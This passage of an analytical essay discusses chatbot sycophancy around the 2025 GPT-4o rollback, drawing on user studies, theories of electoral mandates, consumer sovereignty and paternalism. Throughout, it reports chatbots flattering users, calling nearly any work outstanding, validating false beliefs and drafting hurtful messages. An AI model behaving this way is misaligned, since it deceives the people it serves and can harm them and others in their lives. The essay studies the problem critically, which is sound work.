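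In a further experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. This makes it more likely that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot they used for comparison, though it does not contradict their findings, because they asked different questions.

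In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' five experiments, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say theirs was the most objective.

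These choices look better informed than the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected. People who wanted to feel understood picked the chatbot that made them feel understood, and they did not generally claim that it was impartial. Wanting to feel understood is also reasonable, and people value being understood by their friends without asking whether it improves their decisions. But each sample conversation lasted only three turns, so nobody could have considered the effects of three weeks' use.

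### Whether approval survives the facts

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reflective endorsement. In the study, 2,610 people talked with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no label above the chat, a second saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning and also read that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

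The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they found it and how likely they were to return. Each drop was at most a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The warnings did not make people feel less understood, and they did not reliably change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends.

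The approval largely survived the disclosure, which could mean that it was mostly sound. People may enjoy feeling understood and not mind much where the feeling comes from. But people who had read that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong still seem to have given its verdict about as much weight as people who had not, which points to another explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning does not affect, or that people think a general warning applies to others.

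The warning also left out the most relevant fact, which was that the chatbot had been instructed to treat users' behavior as reasonable and justified no matter what they said. Participants learned this in a debriefing after they had given their ratings. Asking them to rate the conversation again at that point would have tested reflective endorsement much better, with little extra effort.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which eight people rated 71 conversations both immediately and later. Only trust ratings changed significantly, and most of the people who revised them lowered them. This is only weak evidence, because there were so few participants and the result was just inside the usual threshold for significance. In interviews, people often said they had reconsidered because of how the advice had turned out, or because something incidental, such as a work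 message or an article, reminded them of it. Without such a reminder, people probably never reconsider many of their ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their own values. Examples include confirming that the neighbors are running a surveillance operation, calling a partner "toxic", and writing a breakup message that the user sends word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the conversations.

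To see whether users approved, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared conversations that only had the potential to disempower the user with those in which the user's own words suggested that disempowerment had happened.

| What the chatbot could distort | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where it seemed to have happened |
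|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and soon regretted it. They told Claude things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Any approval they had given the advice ended once they saw the results. But the classifiers used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases, so low ratings are partly to be expected, and the table does not show that most people who act on such advice regret it.

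Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Some also acted on them by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and some lost money. Approval in this group stayed above average. After people act, their approval therefore seems to last unless they notice that something has gone wrong, and those with the most distorted picture of events may be the least likely to notice.

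The high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations are harder to interpret. Users had often asked for a verdict or a script, and may have clicked thumbs-up because they got one. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker conversation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others.

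Some people have thought about sycophancy and still defend it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They estimated that about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behavior and 9.5% expressed serious concern. These figures are rough, since they are based on counting words from lists, but they do not suggest that informed opinion is all on one side.

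The defenders included people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, some of whom credited the chatbot with saving their lives. A user who reported working in mental health praised GPT-4o for recognizing the courage it takes to seek help. Another compared its warmth to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychologist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. Other users felt deceived. One had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, but lost all motivation and gave up after learning that the chatbot tended to please everyone.

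The defenders had answered the criticism, which takes far more reflection than clicking thumbs-up. As far as one can tell from a Reddit post, their approval passes the test. The person whose project failed plainly withdrew their approval. The difference seems to be what each used the praise for. Someone in distress can take comfort from kind words without mistaking them for an expert assessment, but someone deciding whether to continue a project needs the praise to be true.

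Noshin and colleagues could not check whether the comfort did people any lasting good. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may defend it sincerely. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Even so, a developer that treats everyone who defends a chatbot as a victim is assuming that their approval is mistaken without testing whether it is.

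### When a developer can conclude that users were wrong

Users' approval is mistaken when it fails by their own standards. They may have relied on a false belief, as Cheng's participants did when they took a response that repeated their own views for an impartial opinion. They may have failed to get what they came for, such as an honest view of a business plan. Or they may later regret the result. Users could accept any of these as a reason for the developer to override their approval.

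Other findings mainly show that researchers wish people wanted something else. If people seek advice from a chatbot nearly as often as from their friends, society may lose something, but that does not show that they have misjudged their own interests. If they become less willing to apologize, the person who deserved the apology may suffer. Harm to others is a reason for an override whether or not the user was wrong to like the reply.

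Lower satisfaction with one's social life falls somewhere in between. Participants in the three-week experiment reported it themselves, so it is a drawback by their own standards. But nobody asked whether they would accept it in exchange for conversations that made them feel better, and some might have.

A developer could pick a random sample of users who gave a reply a thumbs-up, wait a week, and show them the reply again next to a franker one. It would tell them, if true, that the first model praised most plans regardless of quality, then ask whether they still approved of the original reply. For comparison, users of the franker version would go through the same process with an equally accurate description of their model, because people tend to approve less of most things when asked to reconsider.

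Suppose the flattering version gets 60 thumbs-up for every 100 ratings and the candid version gets 50. If users, on reflection, withdraw 40% of their approvals of the flattering version but only 10% of their approvals of the candid one, the flattering version falls behind, 36 to 45, and the developer has good evidence that the flattering version's ratings were misleading. If they withdraw 10% for each version, the flattering version still leads, 54 to 45. In that case, users knew what they were approving of, and the developer would need another reason to override them.

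The developer writes the disclosure in such a survey and could slant it to get the answer it wants. Some people will say they prefer candor because that answer sounds better, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys like this to find out when behavioral data can be trusted, since there will never be enough surveys to replace that data. For example, a developer might learn that thumbs-up clicks are reliable for coding questions but unreliable for relationship advice, and weight them accordingly.

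A survey will not settle whether approval matches benefit for the people whom Sharma and colleagues found believing in conspiracies with Claude's encouragement, because many of them would reject the franker reply even after reading it. Reflective endorsement depends on what they would think if they accepted the facts, so the developer has to judge that on their behalf. This is a serious step, and it is easier to justify when the facts are as clear as they were for the ChatGPT user who had stopped taking medication.

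The experiments compared strong, deliberate flattery with neutral, accurate or disapproving replies, whereas OpenAI was choosing between HH and GG, which were both sycophantic. The experiments give good reason to doubt that higher ratings meant HH was better for its users, but they cannot show how much better off those users were with GG. A correction that goes too far also has drawbacks.

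## Deciding whether the ratings gave a mandate

Suppose OpenAI had gone back to HH's users a week after the trial and found that most of them, knowing all the facts, still liked its replies. This would have shown that their approval was sound. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether that approval obliged it to release HH, because people can like something without telling anyone to provide it.

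The argument that there was nothing to override depends on the difference between liking something and deciding on it. A company overrules people only when it rejects a decision they made, and people decide something for others only when they understand that they are being asked to decide. Holding back the HH version would have denied its users something they liked but not overruled them, because they had never decided what ChatGPT's default personality should be.

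### What an election authorizes

Politicians also turn approval into authority when they win an election and claim a mandate for their policies. The political scientist Robert Dahl called the presidential mandate a myth in a 1988 lecture, *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, and published the argument as a journal article in 1990.

Dahl broke a president's claim to a mandate into four steps. The first is that winning gives the president legal authority. The second is that more voters made this candidate their first choice than any other. The third is that a clear majority chose the president because of the president's policies and wants those policies carried out. The fourth is that Congress should therefore give way when it disagrees. Dahl accepted the first two. But ballots don't record voters' reasons, so the third may be false, and if it is, Congress has no duty to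 give way.

Even landslides offer little support for the claim about policies. Dahl relied on Stanley Kelley, who had studied surveys from Lyndon Johnson's victory in 1964 and Richard Nixon's in 1972. Among voters who cared about certain issues, large majorities agreed with the winner on them. Yet no more than 21% of respondents named any one of these policies as a reason to like the candidates or their parties. In 1980, many of Ronald Reagan's voters were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter than for Reagan.

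HH's result in the A/B test suggests that users preferred HH, but not that they were choosing flattery.

The ratings also didn't entitle HH to become ChatGPT's default. A president without a policy mandate is still president because everyone knew before the election that the winner would take office, but nobody had announced that the version with the best ratings would become the default.

Kelley thought surveys could make the idea of a mandate defensible by revealing voters' reasons. Dahl agreed that this was possible in principle, but pointed out that careful analysis always comes after the winners have told the country what the election meant. A developer has less of an excuse than a president-elect, because it controls the launch date and can, before releasing an update, ask people why they preferred it.

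### What a mandate would require

In Kelley's account of the theory, a mandate needs a message that is clear to everyone, specific enough to direct action, and based on stable views held by more than a bare majority. Dahl's *On Democracy* (2015) lists free, fair and frequent elections and freedom of expression among the requirements of large-scale democracy. These standards suggest six conditions that ratings would have to meet to give a mandate.

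For a vote to give a mandate, people have to know what they are being asked and that their answer will decide something. They need a fair idea of the consequences, which is one reason democracies protect the right to criticize. Someone has to define the electorate in advance, or whoever turns up will decide for everyone else. Votes must count equally. Voters need real alternatives, because picking the less bad of two options someone else chose commits them to very little. They also need a chance to revise the decision after seeing how it turns out, so elections have to be frequent.

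The table applies these conditions to a thumbs-up, a preference in an A/B test, and the choice of an imagined subscriber who has read an honest description of several models and tried them.

| Condition | Thumbs-up | Preference in an A/B test | Subscriber's informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | Only whether one reply was good | Which of two replies is better, or no question at all | Which model to use |
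| Known consequences | Users see the reply, not what training will do with the click | Users see the replies, not what a launch would change | Known faults, but not the effects of months of use |
| Defined electorate | Whoever clicks | The users whom the developer puts in the trial | One person, deciding for themselves |
| Equal votes | Frequent clickers count for more | Equal if each person counts once | Not needed |
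| Real alternatives | None | One other version, which the developer chose | Several models, and rival chatbots |
| Chance to revise | None once training has used the click | None after the trial | Yes, while the model remains available |

Thumbs data meet none of these conditions. Differences in how often users rate replies can alone reverse a result. Among 1,000 users, 900 might prefer a candid style and each rate two replies a month, while 100 prefer flattery and each rate 40. If everyone gives a thumbs-up to the style they like, flattery wins by 4,000 clicks to 1,800, although nine out of ten users prefer candor.

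An A/B test is better on this point because the developer can count each participant once. OpenAI did not say in its two posts about the incident whether it did this. A developer can also choose participants at random, which makes them more representative than people who choose to click a rating.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats random selection as important and distinguishes three roles for people who rate a model's replies. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority of their own. Coyne also offers a reason to treat a bare preference as an exercise of authority. When a developer asks raters which reply they prefer, they may not be reporting on any fact, so their answer can itself be the decision.

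But Coyne thinks raters would have authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer agreed to be bound by them. A well-run A/B test could meet the first requirement, at least for existing users. There is no sign that OpenAI met the second. In a 2022 paper that Coyne discusses, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning an earlier model "to our preferences". When hiring people to rate replies, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Those raters were hired workers rather than ChatGPT users, but the example shows that OpenAI could train on human ratings without giving the raters any say over its goals.

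Asking users outright how the chatbot should behave might not fix this, because their answers could still be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people would probably agree that AI should be honest, but the paper warns that they might respond differently to the logically equivalent statement that AI should not deceive users. It proposes asking people both versions of such questions and checking whether their answers match. Answers that depend on the wording do not meet Kelley's requirement of stable views.

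The subscriber's choice of model comes closest to a mandate, because subscribers know they are making a decision, can compare the options and can change their minds. The people who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o had a claim of this kind. However, each subscriber decides only which model will answer their own questions. A million such choices give a developer permission to serve a million people, but they are not a vote on what everyone else should get. Permission to offer a model is also not an instruction to keep offering it, so a developer that withdraws the model has not necessarily disobeyed anyone.

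### Whether customers can command a seller

Users may not need a mandate if they already have authority as customers. Under consumer sovereignty, buyers' choices should determine what producers make. Economists usually trace the term to William Harold Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Hutt compared buying goods to voting, and argued that economists can judge the productive system only by how far its achievements are "a response to consumers' will" (quoted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2019).

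This argument does not depend on whether flattery is good for people. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt was mainly interested in who holds power in a free society and paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare or market efficiency. *W.H. Hutt and the conceptualization of consumers' sovereignty* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2020) also connects the principle to individual freedom. Someone who accepts the principle can agree that sycophantic replies leave people overconfident and still ask what gives OpenAI the right to decide for them.

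It also does not have to meet most of the conditions for a mandate. Shoe buyers do not need an electorate or a ballot, because each chooses only for themselves. If many choose the same pair, the manufacturer has a good reason to make more.

Demand for a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to make more of it. An encyclopedia entry, *Consumer Sovereignty*, separates two uses of the term. As a description, it means that production ultimately serves what consumers want and that free markets respond to those wants. As a norm, it is a standard for judging how well an economy performs. An economy can meet that standard even if one bakery stops selling a popular cake, as long as other bakeries can sell it. Hutt's principle would count against OpenAI if it tried to stop rivals from offering a more flattering chatbot, but it gives much less reason to say that OpenAI had to offer one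 itself.

Hutt also had to account for producers who care about more than sales. He replied that when they want something for its own sake, they are consuming too. A baker who gives up profit to avoid using palm oil is in effect buying that result. The Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* objects that this makes consumers sovereign by definition. If so, critics cannot use the principle to condemn OpenAI for giving up some return visits to have a more candid product.

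If a company promised paying subscribers a year of access to a particular model, they would have a claim to that access, but the claim would come from the contract and not from how much they liked the model.

Customers have a stronger complaint against a company when they have fewer alternatives. If nearly everyone depended on one company's chatbot, its refusal to offer something would decide the matter for all of them, and Hutt's concern with power would apply to the company. In April 2025, people who wanted more praise could try other chatbots or ask ChatGPT for it in their custom instructions, which are standing requests that users can write. Neither option would have given them HH, but OpenAI's decision did not leave them without alternatives.

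### What changes with a single default

Unlike a shopper's purchase, which mainly affects the shopper, a ChatGPT user's rating can help change the replies that other people receive. OpenAI conceded that, with 500 million weekly users, a single default "can't capture every preference". Suppose 60% of them preferred a flattering default and 40% a candid one. A shop could stock both, but with a single default, either style would disappoint at least 200 million people.

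Choosing a default is therefore partly a collective decision, and people may want something different for everyone than they want for themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related distinction in two books about the internet and democracy. According to a review of *#Republic* in Las Vegas Weekly, Sunstein describes consumer sovereignty as a right to select or avoid streams of information, and thinks it should be balanced with political sovereignty, which involves a duty to join open discussion. Powe's *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the earlier *Republic.com*, describes the contrast as one between the duties of citizens and the wants of consumers.

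A thumbs-up records what someone wants as a consumer, not what they would support as a rule for everybody. Someone might enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel but not want their partner's chatbot to tell the partner the same thing. They could consistently give the reply a thumbs-up and vote against a policy of chatbots taking their users' side.

Sunstein was writing about self-government, and most product decisions, such as how many emoji ChatGPT uses, do not call for a public debate. The distinction matters when a default affects people who do not use the product or influences what very large numbers of people believe, and sycophancy can do both.

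Letting users choose among several personalities would make them less dependent on a shared default. It would also bring back the problem that worried Sunstein. Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, describes people becoming more insular as technology lets them limit their encounters to the familiar. A chatbot that agrees with each user about everything would be an extreme version of this, even if every user had chosen it freely.

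### Reasons to act without a mandate

Even so, OpenAI should not ignore what its users liked. In Coyne's terms, ratings can be evidence even when they carry no authority. Evidence gives a developer reasons to believe something, and those beliefs give it reasons to act. If thousands of people dislike how a model explains algebra, the developer should look into it, though none of them can order a change.

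A developer can discount evidence that comes from a biased sample, or set it aside when better evidence appears. But if users had real authority, the developer could not reject their decision merely because it thought they were mistaken. Their authority would come from who they were and would not depend on their being right. Coyne adds that this authority need not be unlimited.

Clicks are weak evidence that a reply's advice was sound. It is tempting to think that huge numbers make up for this, and a theorem named after the Marquis de Condorcet appears to support the idea. If n people (an odd number) each judge correctly with probability p, independently of one another, then

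probability that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k ranges over every possible majority size, from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. A large crowd magnifies a small shared bias as much as a small shared insight. If 10,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

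Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn that real groups almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence, though weaker versions exist. Flattery threatens both assumptions because it can push many users toward the same mistake, as it did in Cheng's experiments. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that experts could use the theorem to defend a vote among themselves.

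A second objection, harder for OpenAI to answer, is that if users gave it no mandate, nobody else did either. OpenAI owns ChatGPT and has a legal right to decide what to sell, but that right does not show that its choices are justified to the people they affect. Reasonable people disagree about how an AI should behave, and no one can settle the disagreement with proof. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. If experts or developers fill it alone, they may be exercising illegitimate authority over users or coercing them.

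Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the more promising charge, but it depends on whether a company can coerce people through how it trains a model. The rollback is a weak example, since users could switch to another chatbot. A company that quietly made its chatbot more persuasive would be a stronger example, because users would not know they had a reason to leave.

Training on users' ratings does not in itself give a company a mandate from them. Steingrüber and Baum describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a technique for putting values into a model, which doesn't settle who should choose those values. A company could run the same algorithm on ratings from a citizens' assembly or from its own managers. If the company chooses the questions, the raters and the weighting, the result may be "democratic in name only".

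Releasing HH needed a justification, just as removing it did, because the launch gave hundreds of millions of people a personality that none of them had authorized. Positive ratings were evidence for the release, but they did not give OpenAI permission. Coyne warns that companies can engage in "responsibility laundering" by presenting a decision as the raters' while controlling it themselves. OpenAI would have done this if it had told its critics that users had chosen HH. Instead, it said that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility, which was more accurate.

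### What OpenAI did about "democratic feedback"

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI called thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks "user signals". It also promised to explore ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior, to learn how people wanted it to change over time and not just "interaction by interaction". If OpenAI had already seen the thumbs ratings as a democratic decision, it would have had little reason to promise this. One phrase in a public apology is only modest evidence of what OpenAI believed, but it fits the company's other conduct.

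In February 2025, before the incident, OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It published the results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants from 19 countries each read 5 to 20 invented prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

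OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". This process came closer to a mandate than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, because OpenAI recruited the participants deliberately and asked for their reasons. But the participants ranked replies without reading the whole Model Spec or weighing its principles against one another, and nobody later asked them whether they supported the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledged most of these problems and listed "legitimacy concerns" among the study's limitations.

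The study also seems to have missed the issue that led to the promise. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the Model Spec principles behind the prompts, which include "Be empathetic" but not the rule against sycophancy. The CoVal dataset, from the same research, contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated to show what they wanted from a reply. Hitzig and colleagues offer it as a tool for understanding disagreement and state that the criteria represent the participants, "not OpenAI".

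OpenAI had promised only to explore public input, and it did so while keeping the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company has made many changes in response to public feedback, including "democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Members of the public can try to persuade that group but cannot vote.

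## Judging whether an override is paternalistic

OpenAI could have treated users paternalistically even if they had never decided what ChatGPT's default personality should be, and so had made no decision for it to overrule. Most people would call a doctor paternalistic for hiding a diagnosis to spare a patient distress, even though the patient never knew there was a decision to make. Whether the rollback was also paternalistic depends on the definition of the word, OpenAI's reasons, and which users are in question.

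### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic toward someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for them. Someone who does not know what is happening has not consented, even if they have not objected.

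The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism more broadly, in a passage quoted in Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015). On her definition, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or action for someone else's because they think theirs is better, in a matter that concerns the other person's interests or is legitimately under that person's control. The act need not restrict anyone's liberty or aim at anyone's benefit. Shiffrin's example is someone at an academic discussion who takes over another person's question to make sure it is put properly.

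Joel Feinberg, who wrote about the moral limits of the criminal law, asked how voluntary a choice has to be before others must leave it alone. Arneson sets out Feinberg's answer in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. He accepted soft paternalism, which protects them only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because they are mistaken about an important fact, under duress, or too upset to think clearly. The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

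The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill. A person is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and the bystander who could warn them doesn't speak their language. A soft paternalist would hold the person back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist has to let them go.

Dworkin also distinguishes between correcting people's means and correcting their ends. Some drivers care more about safety than convenience but still don't buckle up, so a seat belt law helps them get what they want. A helmet law overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in their hair than about safety. Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that some philosophers call correcting means "soft" paternalism, but here "soft" has Feinberg's meaning.

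### Whether the rollback interfered with anyone

After OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update in April 2025, users could still seek praise from ChatGPT or a rival chatbot. They lost a version of ChatGPT that they had used for a few days and that OpenAI had never promised to keep.

Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a father doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's best interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin does not see an interference with the child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. Users had no claim to HH either, so by this reasoning the rollback does not meet the first condition and was not paternalism, whatever OpenAI's motive.

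But the father does treat the child as incompetent, and a definition that ignores this seems to miss something. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) develops a view like Shiffrin's and argues that omissions and even offers can be paternalistic. Someone who bribes a friend for the friend's own good takes no options away, but still tries to steer the friend by the briber's judgment. Cornell gives the example of a host who serves no dessert because the guests are getting a little overweight, and adds that it would be even worse to serve the dessert and then take it away. Holding HH back would have resembled serving no dessert, while the rollback is closer to taking it away, although many users had complained about HH.

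On Shiffrin's definition, whether an override is paternalistic depends largely on whose business the matter is. How a chatbot talks to someone in a private conversation is plausibly that person's business, but no single user can claim control over the default for 500 million people. So a developer is more open to the charge of paternalism if it trains a model to refuse when an adult asks for encouragement after a bad day than if it makes the default less flattering, as the rollback did. OpenAI said that users should have more control over ChatGPT's behavior, "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", which still leaves the company to judge what is safe.

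A gentler method can be less respectful than a forceful one. Cornell imagines two people trying to help a friend quit smoking. One, a fellow smoker, secretly removes the cigarettes before a two-week fishing trip in the wilderness. The other says that quitting is the friend's choice, but tapes pictures of the friend's children to the cigarette packs, emails photographs of ruined organs and charges the friend triple at the local pharmacy. Although the second person's behavior is less forceful, Cornell finds it worse because it keeps implying that the friend cannot choose well. If this is right, withdrawing a model once and in public may be less paternalistic than keeping it and quietly training it to steer each user toward healthier habits.

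### Whether users had consented

People accept ChatGPT's terms by using it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a later version than the one in force during the rollback, allows the company to change its services in the usual course of developing them. Anyone who does not agree to the changes must stop using the services. OpenAI may also use feedback "without restriction", so nothing in the terms obliges it to follow that feedback.

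The value of this agreement is doubtful. According to *Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert 2023), valid consent requires a person to be competent, free and adequately informed. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued that people do not read privacy policies, do not understand them if they do, and often lack the background knowledge to make an informed choice. Chomanski and Lauwaert nevertheless defend this kind of consent by appealing to the right not to know, which many writers in medical ethics recognize and which allows patients to refuse information about their own health. Internet users might exercise the same right when they skip a policy that would take too long to read, and their agreement could then be valid even though it is uninformed.

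If Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument about privacy also covered changes to a product, it would show that OpenAI was free both to launch HH without asking anyone and to replace it. The argument therefore couldn't explain why one change was better than the other.

Agreeing that a company may change its product is also different from asking it to protect you from praise. Cholbi holds that intervening in someone's judgment is not paternalistic if the person consents to it. A user has plainly consented if they wrote in their custom instructions that ChatGPT should criticize their work even when they sound upset. People who demanded an end to the flattery that weekend had also consented. Someone who accepted the terms two years earlier and happened to enjoy HH had not, so Dworkin's second condition holds for them.

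### Whose good OpenAI had in mind

Some of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned users' welfare. It wrote that sycophantic conversations could cause distress, and its postmortem mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and impulsive actions. But OpenAI also had its own interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode "an embarrassing reputational stumble" for a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and keep adding users. A seller that withdraws a product after customers complain is usually making an ordinary business decision.

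Under Dworkin's third condition, concern for the person's good has to be the only reason for the act. By that standard, OpenAI was not paternalistic, but hardly any company would be, since nearly all can also cite their reputation or the risk of lawsuits as a reason. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong.

A looser test, based on whether OpenAI would have acted anyway without any concern for users' welfare, does not work. Cornell explains why with the example of a helmet law. If every legislator votes for the law to save motorcyclists from themselves, it is clearly paternalistic, even if healthcare costs would have been enough to get it passed. Cornell also doubts that groups have a single motive. Some legislators may be thinking of the riders, others of the state's budget, and others of a generous donation from a helmet manufacturer. The people who decided on the rollback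 probably had mixed reasons too, and no public account separates them.

Cornell judges an act by what it expresses instead of why someone did it. On this account, paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that people cannot judge what is good for them. OpenAI publicly blamed its own training, tests and launch decision, which implies that it made a bad product and does not insult its users. The same rollback would have been more insulting if OpenAI had announced that people could not be trusted with compliments. But careful wording alone cannot keep an override from being paternalistic, because Cornell thinks the meaning of an act can also depend on what could actually justify it. If the only thing wrong with HH had been that people enjoyed it, an apology for a faulty product would not have made the rollback less condescending.

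An override can avoid paternalism and still be hard to admire. If OpenAI had withdrawn HH only to stop the jokes about it, it would not have been replacing users' judgment for their own good, but it would also have shown no concern for anyone HH was harming.

### Four groups of people, one rollback

The rollback affected people with very different interests in HH, and a thumbs-up rate combines most of them into one number.

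| Group | What the rollback did for them | Was it paternalistic toward them? |
|---|---|---|
| People who liked the flattery | Took away something they enjoyed | Yes, if OpenAI did it for their own good |
| People who hated it | Gave them what they had asked for | No |
| People at risk of serious harm | Removed some replies that could make a crisis worse | At most softly, where illness or a false belief made their approval less than voluntary |
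| Other people in users' lives | Made it less likely that a chatbot would encourage users to mistreat them | No, because it protected them from someone else's actions |

Some users who hated the flattery saw it as a way of controlling them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, objects to replies that called people brilliant, visionary and even divine: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." For someone who felt this way, the rollback ended an interference.

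Nobody knows how many people were at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to the hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use. Later in 2025, after replacing GPT-4o as the default, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it suggests how many vulnerable people a default model can reach. Some users are also minors, since OpenAI's terms generally allow use from age 13 with a parent's permission, and Mill's presumption against paternalism applied only to adults of sound mind.

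The first and third groups overlap, because a person in a manic episode may love being told they are a genius. Feinberg would not treat this approval as a voluntary choice that others must respect, especially when the person is about to do something irreversible.

If OpenAI removed HH mainly to protect people at risk, users who enjoyed the flattery and were in no danger lost it for someone else's sake. They could complain that this was unfair, or that OpenAI should have protected the others without taking HH away from everyone. But the removal was paternalistic toward them only if OpenAI did it because it thought they would be better off without the flattery.

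### Grounds that do not depend on what users should want

Even then, whether the override was paternalistic depends largely on why OpenAI thought users would be better off. A developer can have several good reasons to change a popular model without claiming that people want the wrong things.

One of them is harm to others. A man who has argued with his sister about their mother's care might ask a chatbot whether he should cut her off, and it might agree that she is selfish and draft a message accusing her in front of the whole family. He may be pleased with the reply, but his sister never agreed to any of this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that developers have to restrict how people can use AI systems against others, including people who don't use them.

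A developer could stretch this reason to cover almost anything, because most of what people do affects someone else. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, notes that if no conduct mainly concerned the person doing it, people could defend every paternalistic rule as a protection for others. A developer that relies on harm to others should therefore be able to say who was harmed and how. It can clearly do so for the man's sister, but not for a general worry that praise makes people worse friends.

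The model's replies may also be deceptive. A researcher asks for a frank assessment of a grant proposal, and the chatbot calls it outstanding, as it would nearly any proposal. Replacing that reply with an honest one gives the researcher what they asked for. Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases of interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, so the flattery is more plausibly an interference than removing it would be.

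Dworkin defines a lie as an assertion by someone who does not believe it, and it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything. But a developer that has tested its model can know that the model's praise has little to do with the quality of the work. If the developer keeps offering the model as a source of feedback, it is misleading people, whether or not the model itself can lie. OpenAI's terms warn that replies may be inaccurate and that users must evaluate them, but the researcher would not learn from this warning about mistakes that the model calls almost everyone's proposal outstanding.

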